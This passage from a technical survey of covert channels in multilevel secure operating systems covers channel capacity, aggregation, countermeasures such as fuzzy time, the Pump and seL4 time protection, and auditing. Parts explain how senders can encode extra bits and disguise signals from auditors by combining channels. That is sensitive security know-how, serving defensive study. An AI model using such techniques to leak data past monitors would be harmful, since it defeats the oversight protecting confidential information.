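The channel still works even when only one 0 in twenty gets through. If the database held ten votes a second, High could send about 0.3 bits per second, enough to send a 128-bit key in roughly seven minutes. A designer could lower the capacity by adding aborts, but ordinary users would have to wait longer for their updates.

Solomon Golomb showed in 1980 that High should send many 0s no matter how noisy the channel is. The best proportion of 0s falls from one half on a noiseless channel to 1/e, or about 37%, as the chance of a 0 getting through approaches zero.

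### Queues and finer delays

Every vote in the database example takes the same time, but a processor-scheduling channel has symbols of unequal duration as well as noise. In *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996) considered a processor that takes jobs of length t alternately from a High queue and a Low queue. Low submits jobs and times them. A job takes t if the High queue is empty and 2t if a High job goes first, so High sends a 1 by submitting a job and a 0 by submitting nothing. With no other users, this is the channel whose number of possible messages follows the Fibonacci numbers.

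Now add an innocent user at High's level. If this user submits a job while High is sending a 0, Low waits 2t and reads a 1. Let s again be the chance that a 0 arrives intact. Moskowitz and colleagues proved that the capacity is log₂ x, where x is the positive solution of

1 = K·x⁻ᵗ + x⁻²ᵗ, with K = s(1 − s)^((1−s)/s).

Without noise, K is 1 and the equation is the same as in the counting argument. Noise reduces the weight of the short symbol. The capacity falls from 0.69/t to 0.49/t if the innocent user spoils one 0 in ten, and to 0.18/t if it spoils half of them. The theorem also covers pairs of durations other than t and 2t. The same paper describes a similar channel in a token ring, a network whose stations take turns transmitting.

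The result covers only two durations. Moskowitz and colleagues found the capacity harder to calculate for noisy timing channels with more symbols, although they knew extra symbols could greatly increase it. This is a serious gap because real delays can take any value.

Without noise, the extra symbols could greatly increase the capacity. Suppose the shortest possible delay is 10 milliseconds and High can lengthen it in steps that Low's clock can just distinguish. Counting messages as before gives 100 bits per second for steps of 10 milliseconds, about 260 for steps of 1 millisecond and about 490 for steps of 0.1 milliseconds. With a perfect clock and no noise, the capacity would have no upper limit. The capacity of a channel with continuously variable delays therefore depends on how precisely Low can measure time and how much the delays vary by chance, and an analyst has to estimate both.

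### What evaluators assumed

Because the Orange Book required the maximum bandwidth, Gligor told analysts to make several assumptions in the attacker's favour. Some common simplifications lower the estimate instead.

| Assumption | Effect on the calculated rate |
|---|---|
| No other process is running | Too high for a busy machine |
| High and Low synchronise at no cost | Too high |
| High and Low use the fastest operations that work | Close to the best an attacker could do |
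| Switching processes takes the shortest time measured | Close to the best an attacker could do |
| High sends 0s and 1s equally often (simple formula only) | Too low if their durations differ |
| Each symbol carries one bit | Too low if the variable has many values |
| The attacker uses one channel at a time | Too low if several are available |

Tsai and Gligor estimate that other processes can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%, by altering the shared variable or by running between High and Low. An evaluator cannot rely on this reduction, because the machine may be idle or have only one user. Synchronisation also lowers the rate, but High and Low agree on their scheme in private, so an analyst cannot predict by how much.

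Choosing the fastest operation takes some care. Shieh's *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems* (1999) lists times for the system calls in an early version of Trusted Xenix, the later name of Secure Xenix. The call chsize takes 0.4 milliseconds to expand a file and 420 milliseconds to shrink it, but only shrinking changes the number of free disk blocks. An analyst studying the free-block channel who used the faster time would overstate the speed of that step about a thousandfold, and might then slow the whole system down to counter a nonexistent threat.

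Process switching is hard to measure because each switch changes the conditions for the next one. Gligor suggests running very few processes, repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the smallest value. Evaluators also had to be able to reproduce the measurements. A machine with less memory may give longer times because it moves more data between memory and disk.

Shieh found that measured rates were below the estimates, and attributed the difference to other users' load and to noise. Some tests leaked nothing. Using up a resource such as a system table can slow the machine so much that no bit gets through within a second. In those cases Shieh thought it was enough to time a single call until it returned the error, which gives an upper limit on the rate.

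### Sending several bits at once

The assumption of one bit per symbol suits a table that is either full or not full, but many variables can take more than two values. Shieh gives the example of process numbers, which some versions of UNIX assign in order. Low can create one process, let High run, create another, and use the difference between the two process numbers to work out how many processes High created in between. High can send three bits in one turn by creating between 0 and 7 processes.

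Larger numbers carry more bits but take longer to send. The best size depends on how the time to create one process compares with the fixed time per turn, which includes the process switches and Low's reading. If the fixed time is 50 times the creation time, Shieh's formula gives an optimum of five bits per turn, which is about three times as fast as sending one bit per turn. If it is 500 times the creation time, the optimum is seven bits, which is more than five times as fast as one bit per turn.

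These figures are low because the formula assumes that High creates the largest possible number of processes on every turn. Counting the possible messages, with a separate symbol for each number of processes, gives the true capacity. When the fixed time is 50 times the time each process adds, the true capacity is about four times the one-bit rate. An evaluator could therefore calculate a rate of 0.8 bits per second and judge the channel acceptable under the Orange Book's guideline, when it could carry more than 3 bits per second.

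### Using several channels together

An attacker can also combine channels, which is called aggregation. In serial aggregation, High sets several variables one after another before giving up the processor, and Low then reads them all. Low therefore receives many bits for every two process switches, instead of one. Gligor suggests estimating the effect quickly by setting the switching time to zero. For the inode table, this reduces the average time per bit from 21.15 to 15.15 milliseconds and raises the rate from 47 to 66 bits per second. The gain is larger where setting and reading a variable takes much less time than switching processes.

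In parallel aggregation, several pairs of senders and receivers work at the same time on different processors. The senders all have High's clearance, so they can legally divide the secret among themselves, and the receivers can legally reassemble it. Ten channels of 0.9 bits per second could together carry 9 bits per second, but only if the operating system runs the senders as a group and then the receivers. Otherwise the rate falls to that of serial aggregation.

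On a machine with one processor, a single operation may still carry information about several variables. Shieh describes how the UNIX call creat, which creates a file, checks three variables in order: whether there is space for a new inode, whether another program has locked the file for a conflicting use, and whether the table of open files has room. It stops at the first problem and returns a different error for each. Low can therefore get four possible results from one call (three errors and a success), which is two bits.

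Three independent variables would carry three bits. These carry only two, because once the call has stopped at one check, Low learns nothing about the later ones. For N variables checked in order, if all the outcomes take the same time, Shieh's formula is

C = log₂(N + 1) / T,

where T is the time for one complete transmission. With three variables the rate is double that of one channel, so adding the three separate rates would overstate the total, while reporting only the fastest would understate it by half.

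The Orange Book's requirements and guideline treat each channel separately and do not mention aggregation. Gligor thought analysts should consider aggregation anyway, as part of studying the threats at a particular site. An accreditor given a list of twenty channels, each just below 1 bit per second, could not tell from the list whether an attacker could get 1 bit per second out of the system or nearly 20.

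## Reducing capacity with partitioning, delays, noise and pumps

A developer who finds a channel that is too fast can stop High and Low from sharing the resource, or leave it shared and slow the channel down. Capacity is the maximum of I(X;Y)/E(T), so Moskowitz and Kang saw two ways to lower it. Delays make each symbol take longer, which raises E(T), and noise makes each symbol less reliable, which lowers I(X;Y). Most of these measures also slow honest programs, which use the same resources as High and Low, but the better designs mostly slow the attacker.

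### Partitioning

If each security level has its own share of a resource, High cannot affect what Low sees. In static partitioning, the system divides memory or an internal table into fixed portions. High can fill its own portion without affecting whether Low's requests succeed. However, one level may run short while another's portion sits idle, which Gligor warns can slow the system significantly. Partitioning has little effect on performance when the resource is plentiful. For example, UNIX System V can keep a separate set of names for each level's message queues and other communication objects without noticeable loss of speed.

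A memory bus, which carries data between the processors and memory, cannot be divided like this, but processes can use it at different times. Gligor describes a dispatcher (the part of the operating system that assigns processes to processors) with two modes. In normal mode, any processes may run at the same time. In time-partitioned mode, all the processors run processes of a single level during each quantum. High can still slow the bus, but only processes at its own level are running and able to detect the slowdown.

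How much time partitioning slows a system depends on the levels of the waiting processes. If several have the same level, the processors stay busy. If every waiting process has a different level, all but one processor must idle. Gligor suggests letting administrators turn time partitioning on and off, and exempting trusted processes that have been shown not to exploit covert channels. Time partitioning alone does not close the processor-scheduling channel, because High can still end its turn early unless every turn has a fixed length.

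### Delays on error returns

In many storage channels, Low reads the bit from the error it gets when a resource has run out. To slow the channel, a developer can add a delay to the code that returns this error. Ordinary programs rarely see such errors, so the delay has almost no effect on performance unless somebody uses the channel or the resource runs out in ordinary use.

Such a delay slows only one of the two symbols, so it has to be longer than a simple calculation suggests. In the inode-table channel in Secure Xenix, which can carry about 47 bits per second, Low gets an error, and so a delay, only when High sends a 1. According to Tsai and Gligor's simple formula, a delay of about 2 seconds would reduce the rate to 1 bit per second. Millen's method gives 2.5 bits per second for the same delay, because High can use a code made mostly of undelayed 0s. Reducing the capacity to 1 bit per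 second takes a delay of about 6.3 seconds.

The delay must also cover every route to the error. Gligor lists nine paths, through five UNIX calls, for a channel that uses a single flag in the inode record. If the developer puts delays near the start of each call, each delay can be as short as that call allows. But it may not be possible to identify the channel in use at that level, since creat can set the same error code for two channels. The developer can instead delay the low-level functions that the calls share. Three such functions cover all nine paths, but the delay must then be long enough for the fastest call, which makes it longer than necessary for slower calls.

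Because the delays Gligor recommended are adjustable, a site can lengthen them when it moves to faster hardware.

### Random identifiers and decoy processes

Delays are a poor remedy for channels that use everyday operations such as process creation, because they would slow everyone down. In one such channel, Low works out from process numbers how many processes High has created. Gligor puts the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems.

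Gligor proposes picking unused process numbers at random. Low can then learn almost nothing from the gap between two numbers, and the added overhead is negligible. This works less well when few numbers are available, so in such cases Gligor suggests also delaying the calls that read process numbers.

A cruder way to add noise is to run decoy processes that interfere with the channel as other users' programs would. Tsai and Gligor expected this to reduce bandwidth by at most about 75%, which would still leave the inode-table channel with about 12 bits per second. The decoys also take processor time from everyone else.

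Moskowitz and Kang calculated the effect of noise in the database where High votes to commit or abort Low's updates. With 13 voters besides High and Low, raising each voter's chance of aborting from 5% to 20% cuts the channel's capacity by a factor of 11. But honest users then need an average of 28 attempts to complete an update, instead of about two, so the noise slows them at least as much as it slows the attacker.

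High can also counter weak noise by repeating each bit so that Low can average the results. Suppose High's signal lengthens an operation by 1 microsecond, and random timing variation has a standard deviation of 5 microseconds. From one measurement, Low would get the bit wrong 46% of the time. Averaging m measurements divides the random variation by √m, so with 400 measurements Low is wrong only about 2% of the time. If the noise doubles, High needs four times as many repetitions. Repetition slows the channel, but a hardware channel that High can use 1,000 times a second would still carry a bit every 0.4 seconds, and a better code than simple repetition would be faster.

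### Fuzzy time in the VAX security kernel

Hardware channels of this speed were a problem for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX security kernel, which ran several virtual machines on one VAX computer and was designed to meet the A1 requirements. In 1991 Wei-Ming Hu described the company's countermeasure, fuzzy time, which adds noise to every clock a process can use.

The main target was the bus-contention channel. Several processors shared one bus, and a processor's requests took longer when others were using it. Gray explains in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* that High sends a 1 by flooding the bus with requests for a millisecond and a 0 by making none. Low makes requests constantly and counts how many finish in each millisecond. The channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second.

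Low needs a clock to know when each millisecond ends. Taking away the official clock is not enough, because any regular event can serve as one. The VAX kernel therefore intercepted all of these:

- interrupts from the timer
- interrupts that report the end of an input or output operation
- data that devices write directly into memory

The kernel held these events back and delivered them together at the next tick of a clock with random intervals. It also waited for these ticks to update the system time visible to processes, which it rounded to the nearest tenth of a second. Hu used separate "upticks" for incoming events and "downticks" for outgoing ones, so a program's requests to a device also had to wait. The kernel set its timer to random intervals of 1 to 19 milliseconds, averaging 10. The mean time between upticks was 20 milliseconds, presumably because the two kinds of tick alternated.

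Low could now take about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000. High could try to compensate by using more than two levels of bus traffic, but Hu pointed out that the number of bits per reading grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels. He also found that the randomness made most schemes with many levels impractical. Fuzzy time also disrupted synchronisation, because each processor had its own random clock and so High could not tell when Low's readings began and ended.

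Hu reported that the bus-contention channel carried less than 10 bits per second after the change. The change took up 5 to 6% of processor time on benchmarks that ran several programs at once.

Gray thought fuzzy time was an excellent idea but listed several drawbacks that this figure does not reflect. The benchmarks measured how much work the machine completed, not how long each user waited. Fuzzy time held every disk request until one tick and its reply until another, which probably mattered for databases. Programs that control equipment in real time might not work without an accurate clock. The system also could not let High read Low's memory at full speed, because Low could then use that memory to tell High when its ticks arrived.

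The random numbers were another weak point. Choosing among about 18,000 possible intervals every 10 milliseconds takes more than 1,400 random bits per second, and the designers accepted a lower-quality generator to reach that rate. An attacker who could predict the intervals, or work them out afterwards, would undo much of the protection.

### How much could still get through

Hu's team got the figure of 10 bits per second by writing a sender and a receiver and timing them. Gray pointed out that such a test gives only a lower bound on the capacity.

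Gray tried to calculate the capacity itself and could not. Low's next reading depends on when the last tick came and on what High has done since, so the analyst has to consider whole sequences of inputs. If High can change its signal every millisecond, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences in a tenth of a second, and the analyst must find the best way of choosing among them. Hu's team had also thought the problem intractable. Gray later obtained an upper bound in *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time* (1993) by making weaker assumptions about the attacker's environment.

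Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, predicted that a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, or one bit per uptick, would remain with the VAX kernel's 20-millisecond upticks. Trostle proposed countermeasures that included redesigning the scheduler, so the channel probably did not depend on the bus. If the model is right, fuzzy time brought the system's covert bandwidth below the 100 bits per second that the Orange Book called high, but left it well above the 1 bit per second the book called acceptable.

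Gray's alternative, probabilistic partitioning, combines noise with partitioning and is much easier to analyse. All the processors share an accurate clock that ticks every 10 milliseconds. At each tick, a random bit sets the bus to secure or insecure mode until the next tick. In insecure mode, the processors compete for the bus as usual. In secure mode, each processor gets a fixed share of bus time, whether it needs it or not, so High cannot affect Low.

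The channel's capacity is almost exactly proportional to the fraction of time the bus spends in insecure mode. Assuming that High can produce 100 distinguishable levels of traffic, Gray calculated a capacity of just under 700 bits per second with the bus always in insecure mode. Reducing this to 10 bits per second would require keeping the bus in secure mode about 98.5% of the time, at which point a designer might as well partition it completely. The scheme also needs special hardware and deals with only one channel, whereas fuzzy time is software that slows every channel that relies on a clock.

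Fuzzy time attracted interest again when cloud companies began to run different customers' virtual machines on shared hardware. In *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) considered it for Xen, a widely used virtual machine manager. They started from a worse position than Hu because x86 processors have a cycle counter, a far finer clock than the VAX timer.

### The Pump

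Fuzzy time slows everyone's clock all the time. The Pump, which Kang and Moskowitz designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, protects a single connection and is meant to have almost no effect on performance unless someone attacks it.

The connection carries messages from Low up to High, and High can signal through the timing of its acknowledgements. Without acknowledgements, Low cannot tell whether High has received a message or has crashed, and may delete a message that High never read. The system could limit the rate of acknowledgements enough to satisfy the Orange Book's guideline, but this would also limit the legal messages.

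The Pump is a trusted program that stands between the two and contains a buffer with room for n messages. It works like this:

1. Low sends a message to the Pump and waits.
2. The Pump puts the message in the buffer as soon as there is room.
3. The Pump waits for a random time, then sends Low an acknowledgement. Low can now delete its copy and send the next message.
4. Separately, the Pump passes the oldest message in the buffer to High, and deletes it when High acknowledges it.
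5. The Pump measures how long High took to acknowledge each of the last m messages, and uses the average to set the random wait in step 3.

Low therefore never receives an acknowledgement directly from High. If the buffer has room, Low's wait does not depend on how quickly High handles that particular message. When the buffer is full, the Pump cannot accept Low's next message until High takes one out, so High controls when Low gets its acknowledgement. If the Pump added no random wait, High and Low could fill the buffer, keep it full and signal without noise. The worst-case capacity would be 1/O, where O is the fixed overhead time for an acknowledgement.

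Kang and Moskowitz wanted to stop the buffer from filling up without wasting time. If Low waits longer than High on average, the buffer empties and both sides sit idle. If Low waits less, messages arrive faster than High removes them and the buffer eventually fills. So the Pump aims to make the two averages equal. Let H be the moving average of High's acknowledgement times, α the probability that the buffer is full, and s the average time Low then waits for a space. The mean of the random delay is

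A = H − O − αs.

An honest Low loses very little by this, because it cannot keep sending messages faster than High can process them. If a dishonest High replies slowly, H rises and the Pump slows its acknowledgements to Low too.

The distribution of the random delays matters as well as their mean. Suppose the Pump picked delays uniformly between 0 and 2A. When the buffer had room, Low's acknowledgement would always arrive between O and O + 2A. A longer delay could only come from High filling the buffer and holding up a message, so High could send Low a noiseless signal however large the random delays were.

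The Pump instead draws its delays from an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. A random delay exceeds twice the mean about 14% of the time and five times the mean about 0.7% of the time. To send a clear signal, High has to delay for many times the mean, which raises the moving average and slows later messages. A real Pump needs a time limit so that Low does not wait forever, but the designer can make this limit much longer than the mean.

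Kang and Moskowitz then considered three attacks. In the first, High replies quickly m times to bring the average down, stalls while Low fills the buffer, and then sends a symbol. If θ is the shortest time in which High can get an acknowledgement through to Low, each symbol takes at least (2m + 1)θ. In the second, High keeps signalling after the first symbol without bringing the average back down. This saves some time, but High still needs at least mθ, and the symbols are noisier. In the third, High ignores the buffer and signals by changing the average. A change in one reply moves the average by only 1/m of that change, so this is slow too.

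They concluded that the capacity is below 1/(mθ). Since θ is at least O, an average taken over at least n messages gives

C < 1/(nO).

With an overhead of 10 milliseconds and a buffer of 100 messages, the random delays lower the bound from 100 bits per second to 1 bit per second. The designer can reduce the capacity further by making the delays longer as the buffer fills, for example by doubling the mean delay when the buffer is 80% full and tripling it at 90%. Moskowitz and Kang also thought the Pump made even very short messages slow to send, which a limit on capacity alone does not guarantee.

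The bound is less certain than the formula suggests. Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse the attack on the moving average, and wrote that they "feel" the limit still holds under that attack. They also count one bit per symbol, although High could try to encode several bits in one symbol by using finer differences in delay. The random delays make this difficult, but a proof of the bound would have to quantify that difficulty.

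The 1993 design covered only one sender and one receiver, which gives the attacker the best conditions. The Naval Research Laboratory later designed a network version for many senders and receivers and built it as a hardware device.

### Time protection in seL4

Processor caches have since created timing channels much faster than those of the VAX. A cache keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor, so Low can find out what High has used by timing its own reads. Ge's time protection for seL4 deals with such channels by partitioning. It sorts programs into domains, one for each unit of the security policy, and Sethu (2025), in *A Usable System Model for Time Protection*, lists four things that the kernel must keep domains from sharing:

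- **The last-level cache.** The address of a block of memory determines which part of this large cache can hold it. The kernel gives each domain memory that maps to different parts, a technique known as cache colouring.
- **Smaller stores inside the processor core.** These include the fastest caches and the record of recent address translations. The kernel cannot divide them, so it clears them each time it switches to another domain.
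- **Interrupts.** The kernel assigns each source of interrupts to a domain, so that High's devices do not interrupt Low.
- **The kernel itself.** Each domain gets its own copy, because otherwise Low could tell which kernel code High had caused to run.

Clearing the caches creates another channel, because it takes longer when High has left more modified data in them. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain. Unlike a delay on an error return, this wait is meant to hide the variation completely. It is long enough to cover the slowest case, so Low sees the same time whatever High has done, and averaging repeated measurements doesn't help.

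Engineers at ETH Zurich designed fence.t, a RISC-V instruction that provides the reset missing from the processors in Ge's tests. RISC-V is an open processor design that anyone may extend. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues compared three ways of building the instruction and found that the most effective was to erase everything in the core that programs do not directly control. This slowed the machine by about 2%. Wistoff (2024) later put the overhead of closing all the channels inside a core at 1.0% and reported that the mechanism worked in a manufactured chip.

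These overheads are lower than fuzzy time's, and the instruction removes channels that fuzzy time only slows down. However, it works only on processors that have it, and a RISC-V task group is still considering whether to make it part of the standard. In *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors*, Austa, Mühlberg and Dricot (2025) adapted a set of cache-timing tests from Intel processors and ran it on three commercial RISC-V cores. The T-Head C910 showed more distinct timing behaviours than SiFive's U54 and U74, so they expected programs running on it to have more sources of leakage.

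The original form of time protection isolates domains completely, so Low cannot send messages to High. If the two simply share a block of memory, they also share the part of the cache that holds it, and High can signal back to Low by reading from it. Trustworthy Systems, the group in Sydney that develops time protection, wants to close this backward channel. In 2025 Sethu tested ways of doing this on Cheshire, an experimental RISC-V platform, and Sison summarised the results in September 2026:

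| Method | Does it close the channel? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the data between separate blocks of memory when switching domains | Yes, in the tests | Overhead of about 19 to 34% per page of memory |
| Reserve part of the cache for the shared memory | Not by itself, since that part still needs clearing | Wastes cache, which typical Arm boards can divide into only 16 parts |
| Clear the shared part by loading other data over it | No, if the shared memory is too large | Impossible to verify without knowing how the cache chooses what to discard |

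The last method fails because the cache discards data roughly at random, so some old data can remain. The team has since turned to a cache that the kernel can divide at runtime and clear one part at a time. In September 2026 they were still adding the fixed delays that this clearing needs.

Even if this succeeds, a strictly one-way connection gives Low no confirmation that High has received anything, which is the problem that led to the Pump. A designer who wants acknowledgements has to accept some capacity from High to Low and limit it.

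Clearing a core between turns also doesn't affect programs running at the same time on different cores. They still compete for main memory and for the connections between the cores and memory, much as the VAX processors competed for their bus. In 2024 Wistoff described both forms of competition as still under investigation and expected them to require further hardware changes. Until those changes exist, a multicore system can avoid this competition between levels by running only one level at a time, as in Gligor's time-partitioned mode, and leaving idle any cores that level can't use.

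## Auditing the use of channels that remain

When a developer can neither close a channel nor slow it enough, the remaining option is to audit it. The system records the operations that High and Low must perform to use the channel, and an administrator checks the log for signs of a leak. Auditing leaves the channel open with its capacity unchanged and relies on deterrence. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) points out that an audit deters only people who know that it exists and is actively used.

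The audit also has to record the receiver's identity, because that identity leads to the Trojan horse's author. If the log records only the sender, investigators will trace the leak to the innocent user who started the Trojan horse.

### Channels that suit an audit

Loepere compared two channels to show when auditing works. In one, High signals by filling a disk pack. Programs rarely ask for space on a full pack, and one that has just been refused doesn't usually ask again right away. So a long run of refusals to the same user is suspicious, which makes this channel a good candidate for auditing.

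In the other, High signals by causing many page faults (fetches of memory from disk), and Low measures how long its own page faults take. Every program causes page faults in normal use, so a log of them would not reveal the channel. Logging them could also produce so many messages that the system became too slow to use.

The evaluators' rules on which channels to audit were less settled than the Orange Book suggests. Loepere's plan for bringing Multics up to class B2 offered auditing as one way to deal with channels of 1 to 100 bits per second, but documenting the channel in the administrator's manual was enough below 10 bits per second. The National Computer Security Center's audit guide also used 10 bits per second as a threshold. It listed the auditing of faster storage channels as a B2 requirement and cited the Orange Book, although the Orange Book's audit requirement contains no bit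 rate. The guide mentioned the Orange Book's figure of 1 bit in 10 seconds only as a recommendation. Evaluators may have used 10 bits per second as a working rule.

### The missing field

According to Gligor, an audit trail must contain enough data to identify the use of a channel, or at least of a type of channel, along with its sender and receiver. Users must not be able to bypass the audit, and the audit must not flag innocent activity as a leak.

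Ordinary audit records were not designed for this. The Orange Book's requirements for classes C2 and B1 produce a record with roughly these fields:

- the date and time
- the user responsible
- the type of event, such as opening a file
- whether it succeeded or failed
- the name of the file or other object
- the object's security level

These fields show who tried to use which file, the information an investigator needs when someone breaks the access rules. They leave out the shared variable that carries a covert channel, such as the number of free entries in a system table. The variable is missing for much the same reason that the channel exists. The designers did not treat it as an object that holds information, so they did not give it a security label or record it in the log.

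Gligor says that a complete audit needs a record of every operation that alters or views a channel variable, including which variable was involved. An auditor can then match a change by one process with an observation by another. If the record omits the variable, the auditor has to infer it from the type of event and its outcome, which is often impossible.

### Two kinds of ambiguity

In *Auditing the use of covert storage channels in secure systems* (1990), Shieh and Gligor argued that an audit system could meet the Orange Book's minimum requirement and still miss many instances of covert channel use. They identified two basic difficulties, which Gligor's guide later summarised.

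One is that covert use looks like innocent use. In the tables that Shieh later published for Trusted Xenix, the calls open and creat can each both alter and view the table of open files. If creat fails because the table is full, the auditor can tell that the caller has learned something about the table. If creat succeeds, the same record could mean any of three things:

- High has taken an entry in order to send a bit.
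- Low has tested the table and read a 0.
- An ordinary program has created a file.

The correct answer depends on the system's state and the values the caller supplied, and the record contains neither. The auditor therefore can't be sure that anyone used the channel, or which process was the sender.

Auditing is also difficult because one operation can serve several channels. The call creat, for example, checks inode space, the file lock and the table of open files in turn. If it succeeds, Low learns that all three checks passed, but the auditor can't know which of the three variables Low was interested in.

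High and Low can exploit this to hide a message. Gligor describes the general trick of making their use of several channels look like noise. In a simple example using creat, High keeps the table of open files full throughout. To send a 1, High also locks a file that Low will try to create again. To send a 0, High leaves the file unlocked. Because creat checks the lock before the table, Low gets the lock error for a 1 and the full-table error for a 0.

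An auditor who studies the lock channel and the table channel separately sees only errors on each. Each channel looks like an unbroken string of 1s, which carries no information. The message is in the order of the two errors, so the auditor has to examine both channels together to find it.

### The Secure Xenix audit tool

To remedy this, Shieh and Gligor designed extra fields in the audit records for the channel variables. Shieh later explained that a system must audit the states of a real channel's variable to detect the channel's use. In the creat example, those states would show that the table stayed full while the lock kept changing, so the lock must have carried the message. Shieh and Gligor (1996) later described an audit system with an enhanced mechanism for collecting records and a separate tool for analysing them.

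The Secure Xenix tool went into operation in July 1989. In Shieh and Gligor's experiments, it detected all use of covert storage channels and raised no false alarms. Shieh and Gligor concluded that existing audit systems would need major design and implementation changes to do the same. Developers must also find every channel variable beforehand, because they cannot add a field for a variable they don't know about.

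"No false alarms" probably has a narrow meaning here. Recording a variable's state can show that one process changed it and another then observed the change, but not that either process was intended to communicate. Two benign programs competing for the last entry in a table produce the same pair of events, although they are unlikely to do so hundreds of times in a row.

### How much leaked, and what

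Once auditors know that someone has used a channel, they can estimate how much information leaked. For example, if Low tested a table 3,000 times in ten minutes and each test had two possible results, Low received at most 3,000 bits, or 5 bits per second. The true figure is lower if some of the tests were for synchronisation or error correction.

An auditor cannot tell from the log what the bits meant. Gligor points out that High can encrypt the data before sending it, and that encrypted data looks like noise. The auditor can safely dismiss only constant streams of 0s or 1s, and, as the creat example shows, only after checking the other channels.

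This makes it hard to limit the damage after a leak. An organisation that knew which key had leaked could replace it. If it knows only that 3,000 bits leaked, it has to assume that High could have sent any secret of that size that it could read. Gaps in the log add to the uncertainty. The audit guide allows administrators to choose in advance which events to record, which may improve performance. But it warns that they can't predict which events will matter later, and that the loss from not recording them may be impossible to determine.

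### Leaks between reviews

Auditing stops a leak only when somebody reads the log and acts on it. If a channel carries C bits per second and the leak lasts D seconds, High can send C × D bits. If an administrator reviews the log once a day, D can reach 86,400 seconds. At 0.1 bits per second, the rate above which the Orange Book's guideline recommends the ability to audit, High can send 8,640 bits between reviews.

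| Channel rate (bits per second) | Leak in one day | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8,640 bits, about half a page | 43 minutes |
| 1 | 86,400 bits, about 5 pages | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 864,000 bits, about 54 pages | 26 seconds |
| 100 | 8.64 million bits, about 540 pages | 3 seconds |

Losing half a page is harmless when the protected data is very large and any small part of it is worth little. Gligor's example is an archive of up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each containing about 2.1 million bits. At 0.1 bits per second, a single image would take about eight months to leak, and a daily reviewer would have more than 240 chances to notice the leak.

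Gligor was willing to tolerate a far faster channel in this case. At 10,000 bits per second, an image takes about three and a half minutes to leak, so an hour's leak would release less than 0.2% of the archive. Gligor considered this threat negligible and thought an audit would very probably detect a channel that had to run for so long. That may be a little optimistic if the administrator checks the log only once a day, because about 400 images, or 4% of the archive, could leak between checks.

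Gligor's other example is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for a login session of about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks such a key in under 11 minutes, so the attacker can use it for most of the session. A daily review might come after the key has expired and the attacker has read everything it protected. Gligor doubted that even a continuous audit would catch such a short leak, and suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the key would take nearly nine hours to leak.

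A channel just below 0.1 bits per second falls under Gligor's "don't care" policy, so nobody audits it, but over a year it could carry almost 200 pages.

The automatic alarm required at class B3 shortens the delay. According to the audit guide, the system could respond by locking a terminal or ending a process, among other actions. But at 10 bits per second, a response that takes 30 seconds still allows 300 bits to escape, enough for a 256-bit key. An attacker can also try to send slowly enough to stay below the alarm's threshold.

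Auditing may also change which channel an attacker chooses. Gligor expected auditors to detect a noiseless channel more reliably than a noisy one. An attacker might therefore avoid the noiseless directory channel in UNIX and signal through process numbers instead, accepting some errors to lower the risk of detection.

### Timing channels in hardware

Most of this auditing depends on the TCB handling each operation that High and Low use. Programs that signal through a memory bus only read and write memory, without calling the operating system, so the TCB has no event to record. Logging every memory access would require many more memory accesses. Gligor cites channels through this kind of shared hardware as examples where auditing is impractical.

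The audit guide listed the use of timing channels faster than 10 bits per second among the events that should trigger the B3 alarm. A system could perhaps detect this for a timing channel that depends on system calls, but it is hard to see how the software of the time could have detected it for the bus.

### Auditing in commercial Unix

Some commercial versions of Unix adopted covert channel auditing. The Santa Cruz Operation's *Auditable events* (1999), part of the manual for UnixWare 7, lists one type of audit event for covert channels above a threshold and another for every occurrence of such channels. Only an older release, UNIX System V Release 4.1 Enhanced Security, recorded these events, so UnixWare 7 administrators would see them only when reading a log from that release.

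IBM included covert channel auditing in Trusted AIX, the multilevel version of its AIX operating system. IBM's guidelines for AIX 7.2 prohibit channels faster than 100 bits per second. They allow channels of 0.1 to 100 bits per second when absolutely necessary, with auditing whenever possible, and require no special effort to detect slower ones. The Orange Book's figures were thus still used in a commercial product more than 30 years after their publication.

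Each Trusted AIX audit record gives a reason for the entry, which can be "potential covert channel". IBM cautions that this reason means only that someone could have used the event to signal. Like Loepere, IBM considers auditing useful only for fairly rare events, because otherwise the real cases are hard to find among the innocent ones.

### Detection from counters and traffic

Newer detectors look for statistical signs of a channel instead of logging every operation. Modern processors have performance counters that keep running totals of events such as cache misses, so no enormous log is needed. *Fight Hardware with Hardware* (2024) uses these counters to detect and mitigate side-channel attacks across a whole system. The same approach might detect a covert channel through a cache, which causes similar events. But a legitimate program that searches a large database also causes many cache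 misses, and a Trojan horse can signal slowly enough that its totals look ordinary. Even if it avoids detection this way, it leaks information more slowly, which benefits the defender.

On networks, High can signal by varying the gaps between packets. *Hiding the Trees in the Forest* (2026) describes three main ways to detect this, which examine the shape of the distribution of gaps, its regularity or its entropy. More recent detectors use machine learning to combine several such measures. In one experiment the paper describes, three methods that look for unusual data points distinguished seven kinds of covert timing channel from normal traffic, but could not identify which kind was in use, so an administrator would not know how the sender encoded the data.

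The false alarm rate matters because covert channels are presumably rare. Suppose a detector catches every covert channel and wrongly flags only one innocent connection in 1,000. On a network with a million connections a day, one of them covert, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. An alarm would therefore be poor evidence for accusing anybody, but it might be good enough to trigger a mild automatic response, such as adding random delays to the flagged connection, which would slow an innocent user only a little.

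## Covert channels found in evaluated systems

In the 1980s developers began applying these methods to operating systems they hoped to sell to the US government. Honeywell's SCOMP and Multics, IBM's Secure Xenix and Digital's VAX security kernel all had covert channels, some much faster than the Orange Book's guideline advised. The published results include a count of channels at each speed for Multics and timings of individual system calls for Secure Xenix, but little more than a single number for SCOMP.

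### SCOMP

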